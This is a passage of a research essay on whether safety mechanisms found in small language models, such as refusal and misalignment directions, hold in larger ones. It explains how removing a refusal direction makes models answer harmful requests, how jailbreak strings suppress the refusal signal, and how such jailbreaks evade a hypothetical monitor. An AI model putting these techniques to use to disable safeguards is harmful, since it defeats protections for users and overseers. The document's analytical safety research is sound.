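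Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, but the evidence for a sharp cutoff is weak. With one seed, the scores of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B worsened by nearly the same amount, 0.99 and 1.02 points, but only the second change was significant. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is as large as the chat version, showed the effect with only one seed.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its bad behaviour rose after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They scored the rise as a share of the largest possible rise, so a model that goes from 40% to 70% scores 0.5, because it rose 30 points out of a possible 60.

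| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between size and score in this table is about −0.1. The two studies are compatible because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters and used many datasets besides insecure code. They also trained each combination with only one seed. Ministral's general ability fell by nearly seven percentage points, which may explain part of its high score.

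A failed experiment can make a mechanism look absent, and the near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may be an example. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning barely reached the parts of this model that move information between tokens. The fine-tuning adjusted ordinary attention in only 16 of the 64 layers, because the others use a different design. Another way of fine-tuning the model might produce the effect. A null result is more convincing if researchers first plant the mechanism in a copy of the large model and confirm that their search finds it.

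Other harmful behaviours do not follow a single trend with size either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models by reinforcement learning in environments that they could exploit in harmful ways. Larger models exploited one environment less (rank correlation −0.84) and two others more (0.81 and 0.72). *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger of two Gemini 2.5 models flattered users more, but in the next generation the smaller model flattered them slightly more.

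Differences in training may explain some of these reversals. *aiXamine* (2026) concludes that a model's safety depends more on the training meant to make it safe and helpful than on its size. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), most studies of size and safety compare two to five sizes or mix model families, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. It also warns that some trends reverse as models grow, which makes small models less reliable for predicting how larger ones behave.

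### Directions for misalignment

Researchers have also looked inside models for the cause of emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it pushes the original model towards misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported in the same year that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets have very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If one direction caused all emergent misalignment, a monitor could be built to detect it.

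Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the training data. In the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo-3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while the similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence that the effect has a stable signature inside models.

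Both versions of Olmo started from the same weights, so size cannot explain the difference. Anyone who transfers a misalignment direction from a small model to a large one therefore has to check that it works with other training data as well as in the larger model.

### Refusal directions at different sizes

Researchers have compared internal directions across more model sizes for refusal than for any other safety behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at several positions just after the request. Of these directions, they kept the one that controlled refusal best.

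To remove the direction, they subtracted each activation's component along it, at every layer and position:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x$$

Here $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If it were the first of two axes, the activation (3, 4) would become (0, 4). With this direction removed, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for three benefits of yoga.

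Arditi and colleagues extracted a separate direction from each model. Their results are strong evidence that the method works on models of many sizes and that each model has such a direction, but they never moved a direction from one model to another. They also warn that their findings may not hold for larger models, and that the directions might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal.

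The effect also varied in strength. They made the change permanent in six models by editing the weights, then measured how often each model gave a harmful answer on a standard test, with and without its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request).

| Model | With the system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
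| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

In Qwen, the effect of removing the direction in the smallest of the three models was a good estimate of the effect in the largest. In Llama-2 with the system prompt, the effect was five times as large in the smallest model as in the largest. The system prompt seems to support refusal in some way that removing the direction does not undo, although nobody has shown that a separate mechanism is responsible.

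Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They found groups of up to five perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ such that mixtures of them also control refusal:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

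They call the set of such mixtures a cone. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions. An activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If this explanation is right, a researcher who takes one direction from a small model will miss more of the directions that control refusal in a larger one.

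Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where removing one hardly changes how strongly the others appear in the activations, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the direction found with Arditi and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate controls even in a small model. However, all the directions came from training on the same target answers, so some might act on the same mechanism.

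In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 types of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime and asking for missing information. The similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding any of the directions made the models refuse more of everything, in much the same proportions. But when the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Only removing a direction built from all 11 types suppressed refusal broadly.

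Recognising harm may also be different from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and a separate one for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place.

### The extrapolator's circle

Medicine has a similar problem with animal experiments. Before toxicologists can rely on rats to learn whether a substance causes cancer in people, they need to know that rats and people respond to it in the same way. But if they already know how people respond, they don't need the rats. Philosophers call this the *extrapolator's circle*.

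In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott objects to avoiding the problem by assuming that two cases are alike unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott argues that this assumption makes an inference easiest to justify when people know least about either case. Someone who has never looked inside a 70B model has no evidence that it differs from a 2B one, but that lack of evidence is no reason to expect the two to be the same.

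Daniel Steel proposed a better answer in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. *Models and mechanisms* calls this *comparative process tracing*.

Trott explains it with Steel's main example, aflatoxins, poisons from mould. They cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. The body breaks down aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in all three species, but in the second, mice make the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed a type of DNA damage found in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide without exposing people to the poison or tracing the whole process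 in them.

The best stage to compare is a late one through which every effect must pass. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that if a change at the start of the chain still reaches this stage, any differences at earlier stages did not stop it, so researchers don't have to examine them.

Refusal in a chat model can be divided into three rough stages:

1. The model registers that a request is harmful.
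2. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt and write it along the refusal direction.
3. Later layers turn this signal into the opening words of a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues examined the second stage in Qwen 1.8B. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request. When the researchers added a string of characters that defeats refusal, the heads attended to that string instead, and the refusal signal nearly vanished.

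A larger model is likely to differ in the first stage, because it may recognise a coded request that a small model misses. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same coded requests and comparing the signal at the end of the prompt, without tracing how either model recognises harm. If the refusal direction were a bottleneck, this test and an intervention on the signal would cover much of the mechanism.

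The work on multiple directions suggests that the refusal direction isn't a bottleneck. Refusal can pass through other directions, so a match between two models at this one doesn't rule out other routes. The only certain bottleneck in a transformer is the residual stream after the last layer, where everything that affects the output comes together. Comparing two models there is hardly different from comparing their answers.

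Steel's method also requires knowing where differences are likely. Toxicologists knew that species often differ in how they break down poisons. Interpretability researchers have only a few such leads, for example that circuits tend to grow with model size.

Even when two models share a mechanism, its strength may differ. Steel's argument covers whether a cause matters at all, but Khosrowi points out that two populations with the same causal structure can still respond by different amounts. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn to write insecure code before they develop emergent misalignment, so stopping training early avoids most of the harm. This worked on both Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but Llama was safe until step 28 of 40 and DeepSeek only until step 8. A developer who took the stopping point from Llama would have trained DeepSeek 20 steps too long.

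Khosrowi's main objection concerns predictions about things that haven't happened yet. People had already been exposed to aflatoxins, so researchers could look for traces of the process. But suppose that mosquito nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another. People there might use the nets for fishing, and officials can't tell from existing data whether they would, because nobody there has used nets yet.

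A large model that already exists is easier to study than people or regions, since researchers can intervene on it as often as they like. They may be able to test one stage of a mechanism easily even if tracing all of it is impractical. But a developer who wants to use small models to predict whether a planned larger one will be safe is in the same position as the officials. The developer can't compare any stage until the larger model has been trained, and fine-tuning could later change the mechanism again.

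### A hypothetical example: from a 2B model to a 70B model

In an invented example, a laboratory finds a refusal direction in a chat model with 2 billion parameters. The model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and only 5 after the laboratory removes the direction. The laboratory's staff then draft a claim about their model with 70 billion parameters: "It refuses harmful requests by the same mechanism. A monitor that reads this direction will therefore flag harmful requests, and nothing else controls refusal."

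The 70B model refuses 98 of the 100 requests and answers harmless ones, so both models belong to the kind "refuses harmful requests". The staff can use this to predict how the model will respond to similar requests, but not to infer its mechanism. To make a claim they could refute, they have to specify a grain, meaning how closely the mechanisms must match. They choose "the model detects harm, carries that information to the end of the prompt and refuses because of it", and state that the number of heads doesn't matter.

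The researchers test whether both models share an algorithm with one intermediate variable, whether the request is harmful. In each model, they use a one-dimensional rotation to swap this variable between harmful and harmless requests. The output matches the algorithm's prediction in 96% of swaps in the small model and 93% in the large one. The match rate falls to 51% for a decoy variable, whether the request mentions a city, and for untrained copies of the models. These controls are needed because a flexible enough map between model and algorithm would fit almost any algorithm. The result supports the claim that both models have a variable with this role on the requests tested. It doesn't show how the models decide what is harmful, or whether other variables can also cause a refusal.

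In the test for interpretive equivalence, the two models get a Congruity score of 0.85 on harmful requests, but they get 0.82 when the staff repeat the test on recipes. The models are from one family and have similar activations on everything. The staff already had a reason to look in the large model for what they found in the small one, and passing this test doesn't give them a new one.

In the small model, 8 heads that attend to the request supply 80% of the signal along the refusal direction. In the large model, 60 heads with the same role supply 55%. This supports the prediction that text which draws these heads' attention away from the request will weaken refusal in both models, but the source of the other 45% of the large model's signal remains unexplained.

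Each model's sparse autoencoder has a feature for requests for illegal help, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The staff can use the same label for both, but they can't yet say that either model uses its feature to refuse, since the feature might only help predict the topic of the next sentence.

**Transferable direction.** The staff fit a map between the models on unrelated text, then use it to transfer the small model's direction to the large one. Removing the transferred direction cuts refusals from 98 to 40, while removing a random direction sent through the same map leaves them at 97. The staff can therefore use this direction to reduce the large model's refusals, but the model still refuses 40 requests, so something else contributes.

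They then extract a direction from the 70B model itself. Removing it cuts refusals to 15, fewer than remained with the moved direction. This is the extrapolator's circle, because the test that would show how good the small model's direction is has made that direction unnecessary. The same problem would often arise with refusal, which is easy to study directly. Arditi and colleagues could disable refusal in a 70B model for less than five dollars of computing. The small model was still useful because the staff got the method and the hypothesis from it. Moving a direction is more worthwhile for behaviour that is rare or expensive to produce in the large model.

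The monitor needs its own test. It flags 95 of the 100 plain harmful requests. The staff then collect 80 jailbreaks that succeed against the 70B model, and the monitor flags only 12. These jailbreaks work by suppressing the signal that the monitor reads, so it fails on the requests that matter most. A monitor that reads a direction for harmfulness might do better, but the staff would have to test that too.

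They can defend a much narrower claim than the one in their draft: "On requests like those we tested, the 70B model has a signal that tracks harm and contributes to refusal, and removing the direction we transferred from the 2B model prevents over half of its refusals." They can also say that the method for finding the direction worked at both sizes. They have to drop the monitor, and their own results contradict the statement that nothing else controls refusal. Even if removing the direction had cut refusals to zero, another mechanism might have controlled refusal on requests they didn't test.

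### Are prediction and control enough?

Some researchers would call much of this unnecessary. By a pragmatic standard, two models have the same mechanism for a given purpose if the same description lets people predict and control both. Williams and colleagues use a similar standard to judge ways of dividing up a single network.

The standard fits how people use these results. Someone who wants a model to refuse more often can add any of the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues found, without knowing how many mechanisms there are. Researchers can also predict a model's behavior without tracing a circuit. For each of 822 prompts, Li and colleagues measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more malicious answers to the prompts that had been closer, with an average rank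 correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. But the models all had 14 to 32 billion parameters, so this doesn't show that the relation would hold between a 2B model and a 70B one.

One objection to the pragmatist's standard is that people can predict and control a model even when their explanation of how it works is wrong. If Joad and colleagues had only added the 11 directions, they would have seen no sign that the directions weren't interchangeable, which became clear when they removed them. A pragmatist can accept this objection, because removing a direction is also a form of control, and the standard should cover every intervention that matters for the purpose.

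Safety claims are often about situations that nobody has tested. Knowing the mechanism sometimes shows where predictions will fail, which a record of successful predictions doesn't. Once Arditi and colleagues knew that the heads behind the refusal signal have to attend to the request, they could explain why a string that draws the heads' attention away from it stops the model from refusing. A researcher who knew only that the direction predicts refusal would have had no reason to expect that weakness.

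The pragmatic standard is therefore enough for an intervention or detector that researchers have tested on the large model, under conditions like those in which people will use it. If the conditions may change, researchers also need to understand the mechanism well enough to predict failures, and to check that those failures occur in both models. Neither approach shows that a harmful mechanism is absent. A developer can only report how thoroughly they searched the large model, which inputs they used, and how many deliberately planted mechanisms the same search found.
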